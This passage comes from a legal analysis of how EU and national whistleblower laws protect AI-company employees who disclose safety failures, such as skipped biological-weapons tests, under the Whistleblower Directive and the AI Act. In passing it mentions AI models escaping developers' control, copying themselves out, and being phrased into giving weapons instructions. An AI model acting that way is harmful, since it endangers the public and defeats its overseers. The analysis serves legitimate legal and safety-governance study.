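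It is less clear whether she can settle a dispute after it has begun. Suppose the company dismisses her, she sues, and it offers €80,000 if she drops the case. Read literally, Article 24 forbids any agreement to give up her claim. But that would force her to continue a lawsuit she might lose. The drafters' example of an arbitration agreement signed before any dispute also suggests they were mainly worried about people giving up their rights in advance. A court would probably accept a settlement of her claim for lost wages, but not a promise never to report the missing test to a regulator.

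If the company sues her anyway, for example for defamation or disclosing trade secrets, Article 21(7) lets her rely on the disclosure to seek dismissal of the case. Under recital 97, the company has to prove that she does not meet the Directive's conditions. Countries must also penalise anyone who brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower.

According to the European Commission, most EU countries restrict the immunity in Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive, for example by excluding certain kinds of proceedings or public disclosures. Someone who plans to contact a newspaper should therefore check whether her country's immunity covers disclosures to the press.

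### Cancelling a leaver's shares

Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares. Suppose the engineer leaves with shares worth €400,000 and then goes public about the missing test. The company cancels the shares under a clause that allows this if a former employee breaches confidentiality.

Cancelling the shares would probably be retaliation, even though Article 19 doesn't mention shares. It causes a financial loss, and the Directive's definition of a work-related context includes past work. The company would have to justify the loss by arguing that she broke her contract, which it can't do because under Article 21(2) a qualifying disclosure isn't a breach.

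She has no claim to shares that anyone leaving the company would lose, such as those she hadn't worked long enough to earn. If the company lets other former employees sell their shares once a year but excludes her because of the newspaper story, that is probably retaliation too. Her loss would be hard to calculate, because she still owns the shares and their price may rise.

Her position is weakest if the company acts before she has made a report or disclosure, because retaliation has to follow one. Suppose it asks her on her last day to sign a promise of silence, and cancels her shares when she refuses. Article 24 would stop the company from enforcing the promise against a later qualifying disclosure, but it doesn't clearly give her back the shares she lost by refusing to sign. A country might treat the demand as an attempt to hinder reporting, which Article 23 requires it to penalise, but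 a fine wouldn't restore the shares either. She is better off if she reported the missing test internally before she left, because she can then rely on the presumption of retaliation.

If the shares are in an American parent company, the court may first have to decide whether European law applies to the share agreement.

### Trade secrets

*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) lets companies go to court against people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their trade secrets. Disclosing a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement is normally unlawful. Under recital 14, trade secrets include business and technological information that has commercial value and that the company has a legitimate interest in keeping confidential. Information can have commercial value simply because disclosing it would hurt the company's business. A company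 might therefore claim that a memo about a skipped test is a trade secret, and the engineer could reply that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding a breach.

She may not need to win that argument, because Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive makes a disclosure lawful where EU law allows it. Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive applies this rule to qualifying disclosures that include trade secrets.

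The trade secrets directive also has an exception for people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity". According to Abazi (2016), the Commission's original proposal showed little regard for whistleblowers, and the European Parliament pushed for better exceptions. The exception for revealing misconduct could help someone who exposes reckless conduct that breaches no EU rule. But she must have acted to protect the general public interest, whereas her motive is irrelevant under the whistleblower Directive. The exception also defeats only claims under trade secrets law, so the company could still dismiss her.

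A trade secret is better protected when it is reported to an authority than when it is given to a newspaper, because Article 16 forbids authorities to use or disclose it beyond what they need to follow up on the report.

### Hacking, state secrets and lies

Under Article 21(3), a whistleblower isn't liable for how she obtained her information unless she committed a "self-standing criminal offence". Recital 92 lets her copy documents, take them home against the company's rules, photograph the premises or read a co-worker's emails. If she hacks a server, prosecutors can still charge her with hacking, although she keeps her defence under Article 21(7) if the company sues her over the disclosure. It isn't obvious whether logging in with a password that a colleague left on a sticky note counts as hacking, and national criminal law decides that.

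The European Commission interprets "self-standing" more generously, to mean unrelated to the disclosure or not necessary for revealing a breach. A hack that produced the only proof of a breach might then go unpunished. Relying on this interpretation would be dangerous, because it is hard to reconcile with recital 92, which gives hacking as an example of what remains punishable. About half of the countries have also transposed the provision incorrectly, usually by leaving out the word "self-standing".

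Article 3 of the Directive leaves national security and the protection of classified information to other rules. Recital 25 refers to information that the law protects from unauthorised access for security reasons, so a company can't create classified information by stamping "secret" on a memo. But if a company tests a model for a defence ministry and the ministry classifies the results, an engineer who publishes them has no immunity under the Directive. Some countries exclude more than the Directive allows, and a few exclude defence, military or intelligence personnel altogether.

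Article 3 also preserves the confidentiality of communications between lawyers and their clients. This could tempt a company to discuss its safety problems mainly in letters to its lawyers. The engineer can still publish the logs if she has them, but she might not be allowed to publish the letter in which a manager admits that nobody ran the test.

The penalties for knowingly false disclosures can apply even when every published document is genuine, because recital 32 also excludes from protection people who knowingly give misleading information. If the engineer publishes a memo saying that nobody ran the test, and leaves out an email showing that a colleague ran it the next day, she is misleading the public. Under recital 102, the penalties must not be so harsh that they deter honest whistleblowers.

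### What she needs to publish

Reasonable proof of the breach should count as "necessary" to reveal it, because readers have little reason to believe an unsupported accusation and the company would deny it. If "necessary" meant that there was no other way to reveal the breach, the company could object to almost any document by arguing that the engineer could have described the breach in her own words. She also needs only reasonable grounds for believing that a document is necessary, which leaves some room for misjudgment.

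Under Recital 91, the immunity does not cover "superfluous information" that she had no such grounds to reveal. The immunity therefore seems to apply to each part of a disclosure separately. If she publishes the memo together with her colleagues' salaries, she keeps the immunity for the memo but can face a claim over the salaries. Publishing the salaries may also give the company a duly justified ground for dismissing her, even though the rest of the disclosure qualifies.

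How this works for AI depends heavily on what she publishes.

*A memo showing a skipped test.* The memo, signed by the manager, shows that the company released the model without running the biological weapons test. It is the easiest of the three to defend because it proves the breach almost by itself and reveals little else. If it also describes how the company trains its models, she should black out that part. She can probably leave in the manager's name if his role is part of the story, but she has no reason to publish his home address.

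*A full list of dangerous outputs.* Suppose the company does run the test after the release. It asks the model 400 questions about making biological weapons, and 37 of the answers contain usable instructions. The company keeps selling the model, which we assume is a breach. The engineer has all 400 answers.

She could reveal the breach by publishing the figure of 37 out of 400, the date of the test and an email in which managers discuss the results. Publishing the instructions would add very little, since hardly any newspaper reader could judge whether they work. Her best argument for publishing them is that the company might otherwise claim the 37 answers were harmless. But she can answer that claim by giving the full list to an authority, or to a few qualified experts who agree to keep it confidential, and publishing only their conclusion. More disclosure may be necessary to convince a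 regulator than to inform the public.

The immunity in Article 21 doesn't expressly depend on how harmful the information is. Harmfulness matters if a court decides that the instructions were unnecessary, because national law then governs her liability, and under recital 92 the court should consider whether publishing them was proportionate. It would also be awkward for her to rely on the danger condition, because she would be arguing that she skipped the regulator because the model gives people instructions for weapons, after publishing the same instructions online herself.

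A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. The company can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

Publishing the model's weights wouldn't show the breach, which is that the company skipped a test. The best argument for publishing them is that outsiders could then test the model themselves, but even if they found it dangerous, that wouldn't tell them whether the company had run the test.

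The weights could be evidence if the company tested one version and secretly sold another. But she could instead publish a hash of each version, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered. Different hashes would show that the files differ without releasing either, and an inspector could compare the originals. She would probably never reasonably need to publish the weights themselves. They are probably the company's most valuable trade secret, so without the immunity she could face a very large claim for damages.

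## How national laws differ and how they work in practice

The Directive sets only minimum standards, so the same warning to a newspaper can have different legal consequences in Germany and Ireland. The table compares five EU countries with the United Kingdom, which left the EU before the deadline for writing the Directive into national law and relies on its own older law. In the table, "the three conditions" are the failed-report, danger and ineffective-authority conditions in Article 15 of the Directive.

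| Country and statute | Is a danger enough without a breach of law? | What a person must show to go public | Wording for danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany: *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz* (2023) | No | One of the three conditions | Imminent or manifest danger to the public interest because of an emergency, a risk of irreversible damage or comparable circumstances |
| France: Sapin II Act (2016, amended 2022) | Yes, if there is a threat or harm to the general interest | One of the three conditions, but only a failed report counts if the disclosure harms national defence or security | Imminent or manifest danger to the general interest (for information from work) |
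| Ireland: Protected Disclosures Act (2014, amended 2022) | Yes, if it is likely to endanger someone's health or safety | One of the three conditions, and a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true | Almost the same as in the Directive |
| Netherlands: *Wet bescherming klokkenluiders* (2023) | Yes, if improper conduct causes it and the public interest is at stake | One of the three conditions | Imminent or real danger to the public interest |
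| Sweden: Act 2021:890 | Probably, if it amounts to misconduct that the public has an interest in knowing about | One of the three conditions, or another good reason | Imminent or manifest danger to life, health or safety, or a risk of extensive environmental damage |
| United Kingdom: Employment Rights Act 1996 | Yes, if it is likely to endanger someone's health or safety | Usually an earlier report or a fear of retaliation, unless the failure is exceptionally serious; going public must also be reasonable | None, but the failure can be "of an exceptionally serious nature" |

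### Danger without a breach

Suppose the engineer's company did run the weapons test, and the model passed. A month after the release, she finds a simple way to phrase questions that makes the model explain how to produce a biological weapon. Her managers refuse to fix the problem, and we assume no rule requires them to.

In Germany she probably has no protection under the *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz* (whistleblower protection act). The act covers more than the Directive does, including every criminal offence and many lesser offences against rules that protect life or health, but her warning must still concern a breach. She could argue that her managers will be guilty of negligent homicide once somebody dies. But German law, like the Directive, protects a warning about a future breach only if the breach is very likely, and a small chance of many deaths doesn't meet that standard.

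If a whistleblower does have a breach to report, section 32 of the German act sets the conditions for going public. It improves on the Directive's failed-report condition by also protecting her if she received no feedback about any action by the deadline, even if the authority did act.

The danger condition in section 32 looks slightly narrower than the Directive's. The Directive gives an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage as examples of a danger, while section 32 requires the danger to exist because of one of these or something comparable. This should make little difference to safety warnings, since death and serious injury are irreversible, but it could matter more to someone who warns that a payment company is about to lose its customers' money.

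French law would protect the engineer much better. The Sapin II Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reveals a crime, a breach of various kinds of law, or "a threat or harm to the general interest". Until 2022, the threat or harm had to be serious. The act's danger clause doesn't mention a breach either, so the engineer could go straight to the press if the weapons instructions create an imminent or manifest danger, even though her employer has broken no rule.

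French law also covers people outside the workplace who have personal knowledge of the problem. A customer who found the same weakness in the model could qualify, although the Directive would not cover them. But for people outside the workplace, the danger has to be both serious and imminent, not just obvious.

The French act protects only whistleblowers who act in good faith and without direct financial reward. If the disclosure would harm national defence or security, the danger condition doesn't apply, and the whistleblower has to report to an authority and wait. She can ask the Defender of Rights, an independent public official, for an opinion on whether she counts as a whistleblower, but the answer can take up to six months, so it is little help if she thinks a danger is imminent.

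Dutch law falls between German and French law. It covers dangers to public health, safety or the environment, but only if they result from improper acts or omissions. The public interest must also be at stake, which means that the problem must affect more than personal interests and be serious, extensive or part of a pattern. The engineer would have to show that it was improper to keep selling the model. This requirement resembles the European Court of Human Rights' category of lawful but reprehensible conduct, and it raises the same difficulty when managers sincerely believe the risk is small.

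Irish law lists a danger to someone's health or safety as a "relevant wrongdoing", even if nobody behaved improperly, and its conditions for going public apply to everything on the list. The engineer would first have to show that the model is *likely* to endanger someone, and then that the danger may be imminent or manifest. The first step could be harder than the second for a disaster that would kill many people but will probably never happen.

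### Sweden's right to tell the press

Article 15(2) of the Directive exempts people from the conditions for public disclosure if they go straight to the press under national rules that protect freedom of expression and information. Sweden has such rules in its constitution. Its Freedom of the Press Act lets people give journalists information on any subject for publication, with exceptions that include espionage and certain duties of secrecy. Public bodies generally may not try to identify a journalist's source, and may not punish the source. A nurse at a public hospital can therefore call a newspaper without reporting to anyone first or showing that there is a danger.

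Sweden could probably have kept this right without Article 15(2), since countries may go beyond the Directive. But Article 15(2) stops employers from arguing that EU law has added new conditions to the right.

The constitutional ban on reprisals binds public bodies. A 2017 statute extends it to some private companies that provide publicly funded services, such as schools and health care, but AI companies normally aren't among them. If an engineer at an AI company discovers a danger and tells a journalist, the state generally can't prosecute her, but her employer can treat the disclosure as disloyal and dismiss her unless she meets the conditions for protection in the 2021 act. An inspector at a public authority who learned of the same danger would often be freer to tell the press.

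### "Exceptionally serious" failures in the United Kingdom

The British rules are in three sections of the Employment Rights Act 1996. Section 43B lists what a worker may disclose, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations and information that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

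Section 43G contains the ordinary rules for going public. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and must not be acting for personal gain. She must have already told her employer or the regulator, or reasonably believe that telling them would lead to retaliation. If there is no designated regulator, it is enough that she expects her employer to conceal or destroy the evidence. Going public must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, including how serious the problem is and whom she tells.

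Under section 43H, a worker who discloses an exceptionally serious failure does not need to have reported it earlier or to fear retaliation, but must still meet the other requirements. This is the nearest British equivalent to the Directive's danger condition, but it depends on how serious the problem is, not on how imminent or obvious the harm is. A disclosure about a factory that could kill thousands of people at some unknown time might qualify more easily under section 43H than under the Directive.

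Section 43H is also stricter than the Directive because the failure must actually be exceptionally serious, whereas the Directive protects someone who reasonably believes that there may be a danger. A tribunal could therefore accept that the engineer's belief was reasonable and still decide that the failure wasn't serious enough.

The word "likely" in section 43B could also be a problem for the engineer. In *Kraus v Penson*, a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. If a tribunal applied this interpretation and asked whether a biological attack was more likely than not, she would lose. She should argue that the question is whether people are likely to be *in danger*, and that they already are if anyone can get the instructions from the model. Her argument seems right, since a person can be in danger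 without being likely to die.

A British employer can also sometimes lawfully rebut a public accusation. In *Jesudason v Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), a hospital had written letters to third parties rejecting a former surgeon's allegations about it. The Court of Appeal agreed that the letters had harmed him, but he lost because the hospital wrote them to correct damaging and partly misleading information, not to punish him for his disclosures. Someone who goes to the press can expect her employer to dispute her story in public, and she may have no legal remedy if it does.

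### What the Commission found in July 2024

The European Commission reviewed how the 27 countries had transposed the Directive in its conformity report of 3 July 2024, which EU Monitor reproduces. It found that several countries had left out the specific circumstances in Article 15, such as a risk of irreversible damage or of someone destroying the evidence. A few had wrongly defined the danger to the public interest or the risk of retaliation.

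Some mistakes in implementing a directive matter more than others, because national judges must interpret their law in line with the directive only as far as the law's wording allows. If a statute protects disclosures about an "imminent or manifest danger" but leaves out the directive's examples, a judge can still take them into account. But if the statute requires the danger to be both imminent and manifest, the judge may be unable to correct this in a dispute between an employee and a private company.

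The Commission also described the examples in Article 15 as "constitutive circumstances" and named a risk of irreversible damage as one of them. This supports the view that such a risk always meets the danger condition, even if the danger is neither imminent nor manifest. The Commission's opinion doesn't bind the courts, but a whistleblower's lawyer could cite it.

Other errors in national laws affect whistleblowers before they go to the press. Several countries required whistleblowers to report internally first, or let them go straight to an authority only in certain circumstances. Some hadn't explicitly protected people who report to EU institutions, which could be a serious gap for anyone who contacts the AI Office.

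The report doesn't identify which country made which of these mistakes, so an employee can't use it to check their own country's law. It is also becoming outdated, as Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had amended their laws by April 2026, according to Nowers. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor noted that same month that the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the substance of the faults it had found.

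The Commission did act against Slovakia over a newer law. In December 2025 the Slovak parliament voted to replace the country's whistleblower protection office with a new one. The Commission started infringement proceedings, arguing that the Directive requires independent authorities (ČT24, *EK zahájila řízení s Bratislavou kvůli zrušení úřadu pro ochranu whistleblowerů*). Slovakia's Constitutional Court had meanwhile suspended the law, so the old office kept operating. If a government replaces an independent authority with one it controls, a whistleblower has a better argument that reporting to the new one would be useless.

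### Scoring the 27 laws

The most systematic comparison is the *Raising the Floor EU Report*, which Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, prepared for the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) and published in 2026. The group's researchers read the statutes of all 27 EU countries as they stood on 31 December 2025, and outside experts reviewed many of the country assessments. Each country received 0, 0.5 or 1 point on each of 20 standards. The average score was 14.2 out of 20. Cyprus and Romania scored highest, with 18, and Germany scored lowest, with 10.

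Public disclosure was one of the stronger areas. The researchers judged that 22 countries substantially protected disclosures that meet the Directive's criteria, three partly protected them and two didn't. But a whistleblower who meets the criteria still has to win her case and support herself until it ends. The next table gives the five EU countries' scores on the standards that matter most for this.

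| Standard | Germany | France | Ireland | Netherlands | Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure rights without loopholes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reasonable belief is enough to qualify | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Burden of proof on the employer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full compensation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interim relief | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal costs | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
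| Total for all 20 standards | 10 | 16 | 16.5 | 12 | 13 |

The scores of zero for burden of proof are probably too harsh. The Government Accountability Project criticises laws that let an employer win by proving "justified reasons" for a dismissal, because it thinks the employer should have to prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with the disclosure. But only a recital of the Directive uses that stricter wording, so a country that copied Article 21(5) faithfully could lose points. The Project is right, though, that the looser wording encourages employers to look for a justification after the disclosure.

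The researchers found that protection is weakest for *duty speech*, meaning warnings that people give as part of their job. Suppose the engineer's job is to test models, and she tells her manager in a weekly update that one failed. In 21 countries, the researchers found no adequate protection for such a warning, usually because the law protects people only if they use the official reporting channels. She could lose her job over the update before she even thinks of herself as a whistleblower. If she plans to go further, she should therefore repeat the warning through the official channel.

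Some laws also start protecting people too late. In five countries, and in the Belgian public sector, protection begins only when someone submits a report. An employer that catches the engineer copying the logs or consulting an adviser could dismiss her before she reports anything. In the Czech Republic, this restriction comes from case law. The Government Accountability Project cites an October 2025 Supreme Administrative Court decision in a case brought by the head of the state medicines institute, who had lost her post.

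The total scores have limitations. Every standard has the same weight, so a country gains as much from publicising its rules as from making employers prove their reasons for acting against a whistleblower. The study also assesses how the laws are designed, not how many whistleblowers they have protected. The researchers couldn't compare court rulings systematically because countries publish them in different ways and languages.

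### Evidence from practice

An April 2026 report by Corina Rebegea and Marie Terracol looked more at practice. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, published it with the Whistleblowing International Network. According to Nowers, who contributed to the report, 19 national experts drew on case law, the work of national authorities and monitoring by campaign groups. Penalties for violating whistleblowers' rights ranged from €15 to €1 million, but authorities rarely imposed them and usually chose low amounts when they did. Courts and authorities rarely gave whistleblowers their jobs back. Authorities also handled few formally recognised whistleblower reports, which may mean that people don't know about the law or that officials interpret it narrowly.

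The scoring study also found the remedies weak, but the two findings are not fully independent because many of the same national experts worked on both reports.

Luxembourg, the country that convicted Raphaël Halet, was a surprising exception in the VoiceGuard interviews. There, 80% of respondents thought their reports had been handled professionally, and 60% felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. The project interviewed so few whistleblowers that the Luxembourg figures must come from a handful of people.

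The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, consulted 84 organisations about their experience for its *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937*. According to the technical annex, it consulted 67 of them during visits to Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania in February and March 2026. Forty organisations completed a questionnaire, and 26 of these had worked on whistleblowing cases since their country transposed the Directive.

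Forty answers are few for judging a law that covers 27 countries. Public authorities gave 13 of them, and business and employer organisations gave only four. Twelve came from Denmark and four from Romania. The consultation can show what problems these organisations notice, but not how often whistleblowers who go public keep their jobs.

The annex also shows how easily people can misunderstand Article 15. Its summary says that public disclosures are protected only if earlier reports led to no action or the breach poses an imminent danger. It leaves out manifest danger and the entire condition covering ineffective authorities. An employee who relied on this summary might wait months in cases where the Directive would let her go to the press immediately.

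### Few winners in Ireland

Ireland came joint fifth in the scoring study, but workers there rarely win claims of *penalisation*, the Irish term for retaliation. Lewis Silkin's *The Penalisation Paradox* (2026) counts decisions on these claims, excluding dismissals, by Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment disputes. New claims rose from 136 in 2024 to 474 in 2025. Of the 115 claims that the Commission heard in 2025 and in 2026 up to the end of November, only two succeeded.

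In Ireland, 22 of the 61 cases heard in 2025 failed before the employer had to prove anything, because the disclosure wasn't protected or the worker couldn't show penalisation or detriment. Some workers had complained about a personal conflict, which the law doesn't cover. These figures suggest that even the first steps towards the presumption of retaliation are hard without a lawyer.

Lewis Silkin, a law firm, wrote the article for employers. Employers may settle the strongest claims before a hearing, so its figures don't prove that the law fails honest whistleblowers. The firm also cites wider research by Milán Paradela and Kierans, in which workers won 10.3% of 428 decisions between 2015 and 2026. Both figures include people who didn't go public. Those who did could have better chances, because a disclosure in a newspaper is easy to prove, or worse chances, because they have to meet more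 conditions.

Whistleblowing claims have also risen sharply in Britain. In *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, Hodge (2026) lists several explanations, including better protection, bad corporate governance and AI tools that make complaints quicker to write. The rise therefore doesn't show whether employees have become safer.

### The Commission's unfinished evaluation

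Article 27 of the Directive requires the Commission to evaluate how the Directive works and consider whether it needs changes. The Commission had promised a report by the end of 2026. Work was still under way on 27 November, when experts from the 27 countries met in Brussels to discuss a supporting study's preliminary findings and national statistics for 2024 and 2025, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije). The notice contains no findings on public disclosure.

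Nowers reports that campaigners fear the EU's current effort to reduce administrative burdens could weaken the Directive if lawmakers reopen it. In Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers*, Terracol asks governments to fix and enforce their national laws instead.

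## Whether a catastrophic AI risk counts as a breach of EU law

We have assumed so far that EU law required the weapons test the engineer's company skipped. That depends on the AI Act, and her protection depends on one sentence in it. Article 87, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces, applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". It does not mention dangers that break no rule.

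### Before and after 2 August 2026

Before Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Directive protected a worker at an AI company only if the problem also broke another rule that the Directive covered. Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's examples: product safety, consumer protection, privacy and personal data, and information security. An employee could have reported that her company trained a model on medical records without permission, or left customers' data on an open server. A model that explained how to make a nerve agent would probably not have fitted any of these areas, unless the company had built it into a product with its own safety rules.

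The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for employees of AI companies, disagreed. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. But Article 2 of the Directive covers product safety only through "the Union acts set out in the Annex", and the annex is older than the AI Act. Article 2 also covers breaches relating to the internal market, which might include breaches of the AI Act, since it is partly an internal market law. But if either argument were right, the EU would hardly have needed Article 87 of the AI Act.

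The dispute still matters to someone who reported a breach of the AI Act in June 2026 and lost her job in September. She needed reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covered her information, and the Commission had said publicly that protection for such reports would start only in August. She can report the breach again now, but that won't help her with the earlier dismissal.

A breach that predates Article 87 is less of a problem. The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). (Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.) An engineer who now reports that her company unlawfully skipped a test in November 2025 is still reporting an infringement of the Act.

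### A regulation that points to a directive

The EU can extend the Directive to a new law by adding that law to the annex. By the end of 2024, six later acts had amended the Directive, including the Digital Markets Act and a regulation on crypto-assets, according to EUR-Lex. The AI Act was not one of them. The full title of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists nine laws that it amends, and the Directive is not among them. The Act therefore relies on Article 87 alone to apply the Directive.

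This could hurt the engineer if her country's whistleblower law lists the EU acts it covers and the AI Act hasn't been added. She could argue that Article 87 of the AI Act applies directly, even between her and a private company, because it is part of a regulation. The company could reply that Article 87 only makes a directive apply, and a directive binds states. Article 19 of the Whistleblower Directive, for instance, requires countries to prohibit retaliation but doesn't prohibit it itself.

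The company probably has the better argument, because a closed list leaves a judge little room to read the AI Act into national law. So the engineer should check whether her country's law names the AI Act or covers EU law in general terms before she relies on Article 87. The Government Accountability Project's comparison of the 27 laws doesn't show this, because it describes them as they stood seven months before Article 87 took effect.

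### What the Act requires of the most capable models

The strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The definition in Article 3(65) has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
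- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build on the model.

A model that helps a terrorist start a pandemic fits this definition if weaker models couldn't have given the same help. A model that escapes its developers' control fits it less clearly, because it might escape before any customer has used it.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, removes most of this doubt. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups for its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). It names four risks that every company following the chapter must assess:

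- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse.
- *Loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation* of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

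The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions the same four risks, together with threats to fundamental rights. The Act is therefore meant to address dangers such as an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable model, but an employee who warns about one still has to show that the company breached a duty. Four duties in Article 55 are relevant here.

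| Duty in Article 55 | What the Code adds | Example of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Qualified testers, state-of-the-art methods and usually an outside evaluator | Nobody tests whether the model can help make a biological weapon |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and assess it again | Managers release a model whose risk their own assessment found unacceptable |
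| Track and report serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The company hides evidence that its model contributed to a death |
| Protect the model and its hardware | Safeguards against theft, including by insiders, and against the model copying itself out | Any contractor can download the weights |

Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

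The engineer's company almost certainly broke the law if its model has systemic risk. The Code requires a full risk assessment before release, which must cover four risks, including biological weapons. A company that hasn't signed the Code must show that it complies in some other way, which is hard if its only evidence is a falsely ticked checklist item.

If the model doesn't have systemic risk, Article 55 doesn't apply, and the test may have been required only by the company's own policy. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities needed for systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The engineer may not know how much computing power the training used, but it is enough that she had good reason to think the model was above the threshold, for example because her managers said it was.

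### A company that follows every rule

The Act does not set a maximum number of deaths that a company may risk. Under the Code, each company writes down its criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them, and uses them to decide whether to go ahead.

Suppose a company accepts a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 per year that its model will enable an attack that kills a million people. Its testers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, but an engineer who has seen the same results puts it at 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths are 10 a year on the company's estimate and 1,000 on hers. She still has no breach to report if the company tested the model properly, added safeguards and justified its criteria.

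She may still find a breach in how the company arrived at its number. The Code is quite specific about testing:

- Testers should have enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
- They should be at least as good at getting dangerous answers out of the model as the criminals the company is worried about.
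- Independent outsiders should test it too, with exceptions, for instance if the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe.

If the testers had four days and saw only the version with all its safeguards, the engineer can report that. Legally, this is a much better warning than saying the company's estimate is a hundred times too low. The Code isn't law, and a company may be able to justify a shorter test, but she needs only reasonable grounds for thinking the evaluation fell short of what Article 55 requires.

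This doesn't help someone whose objection is more basic. An employee may find no fault with her employer's tests or their results and still think that nobody knows how to control the next generation of models and that no company should build them. The fear that AI could end human civilisation often takes this form, and it fits the Directive badly because the danger comes from what a whole industry is doing lawfully.

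### Obeying the letter of the Act

The Directive also counts conduct as a breach if it defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. Article 87 of the AI Act probably brings in this part of the definition too. A company could argue that only a real violation of the Act counts, because Article 87 uses the word *infringements* and the Directive uses *breaches*. But this difference seems to be an accident of the English text. The German versions of both laws use *Verstöße*, the French versions both use *violations*, and all the language versions have equal force.

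The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, restates that the Act's purpose includes "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". An engineer might argue that a model that could kill millions defeats this purpose, whatever tests it has passed. But the same sentence also includes promoting the use of AI and supporting innovation among the Act's aims. A company that takes a risk honestly, after complying with the Act, can argue that it is acting within the balance lawmakers chose.

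According to Recital 42 of the Directive, the phrase refers to *abusive practices*, which look lawful but defeat the law's purpose. It would probably be abusive for a company to write acceptance criteria that no model could ever fail, for example by treating a risk as unacceptable only if an attack is certain. The same is probably true of dividing one training run between two subsidiaries on paper so that neither appears to cross the computing threshold. Both might also be plain infringements. The Code supports this approach, because its signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

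So the wording about purpose helps an employee who has caught her company exploiting loopholes in the rules, but does little for one who thinks the rules are too weak.

That second employee's protection depends mainly on where she works. Article 2(2) of the Directive lets countries protect warnings about acts it doesn't cover, and France, Ireland and the Netherlands protect some warnings about dangers that don't involve a breach of law. An engineer in Paris could therefore be protected for a warning that might get a colleague in Berlin fired. The colleague would have to rely on Article 10 of the Convention, and her warning would probably fall under the weakest kind of public interest in *Halet*.

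### A promise about risks as well as breaches

One passage of the Code, Measure 8.3, doesn't depend on a breach. Under this measure, companies should promote a *healthy risk culture*. In its examples, staff are comfortable raising concerns, the company tells them about its whistleblower policy every year, and it doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The last example covers the engineer who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, even if her employer has complied with every duty.

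It is unclear whether the promise covers disclosures to the press. The Code refers to "publishing or providing information", which might include the press, but the sentence mentions only "competent authorities". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the promise as covering disclosures to oversight authorities, which seems the more natural reading.

The promise is also weak. It is one of seven examples joined by "and/or", so a company could presumably have a healthy risk culture without it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this part of the Code, focuses on who in a company is responsible for which risks and analyses Measure 8.3 in less depth. An employee probably can't sue over the Code, since it is a voluntary arrangement between companies and the AI Office. But she can report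 retaliation to the AI Office as evidence that the company isn't managing its risks as it promised. This gives a company that relies on the Code to prove its compliance some reason not to retaliate.

### Military use, research and internal models

The AI Act doesn't cover some of the settings in which a catastrophe could begin. Article 87 protects people who report breaches of the Act, so it doesn't protect people who warn about risks in those settings.

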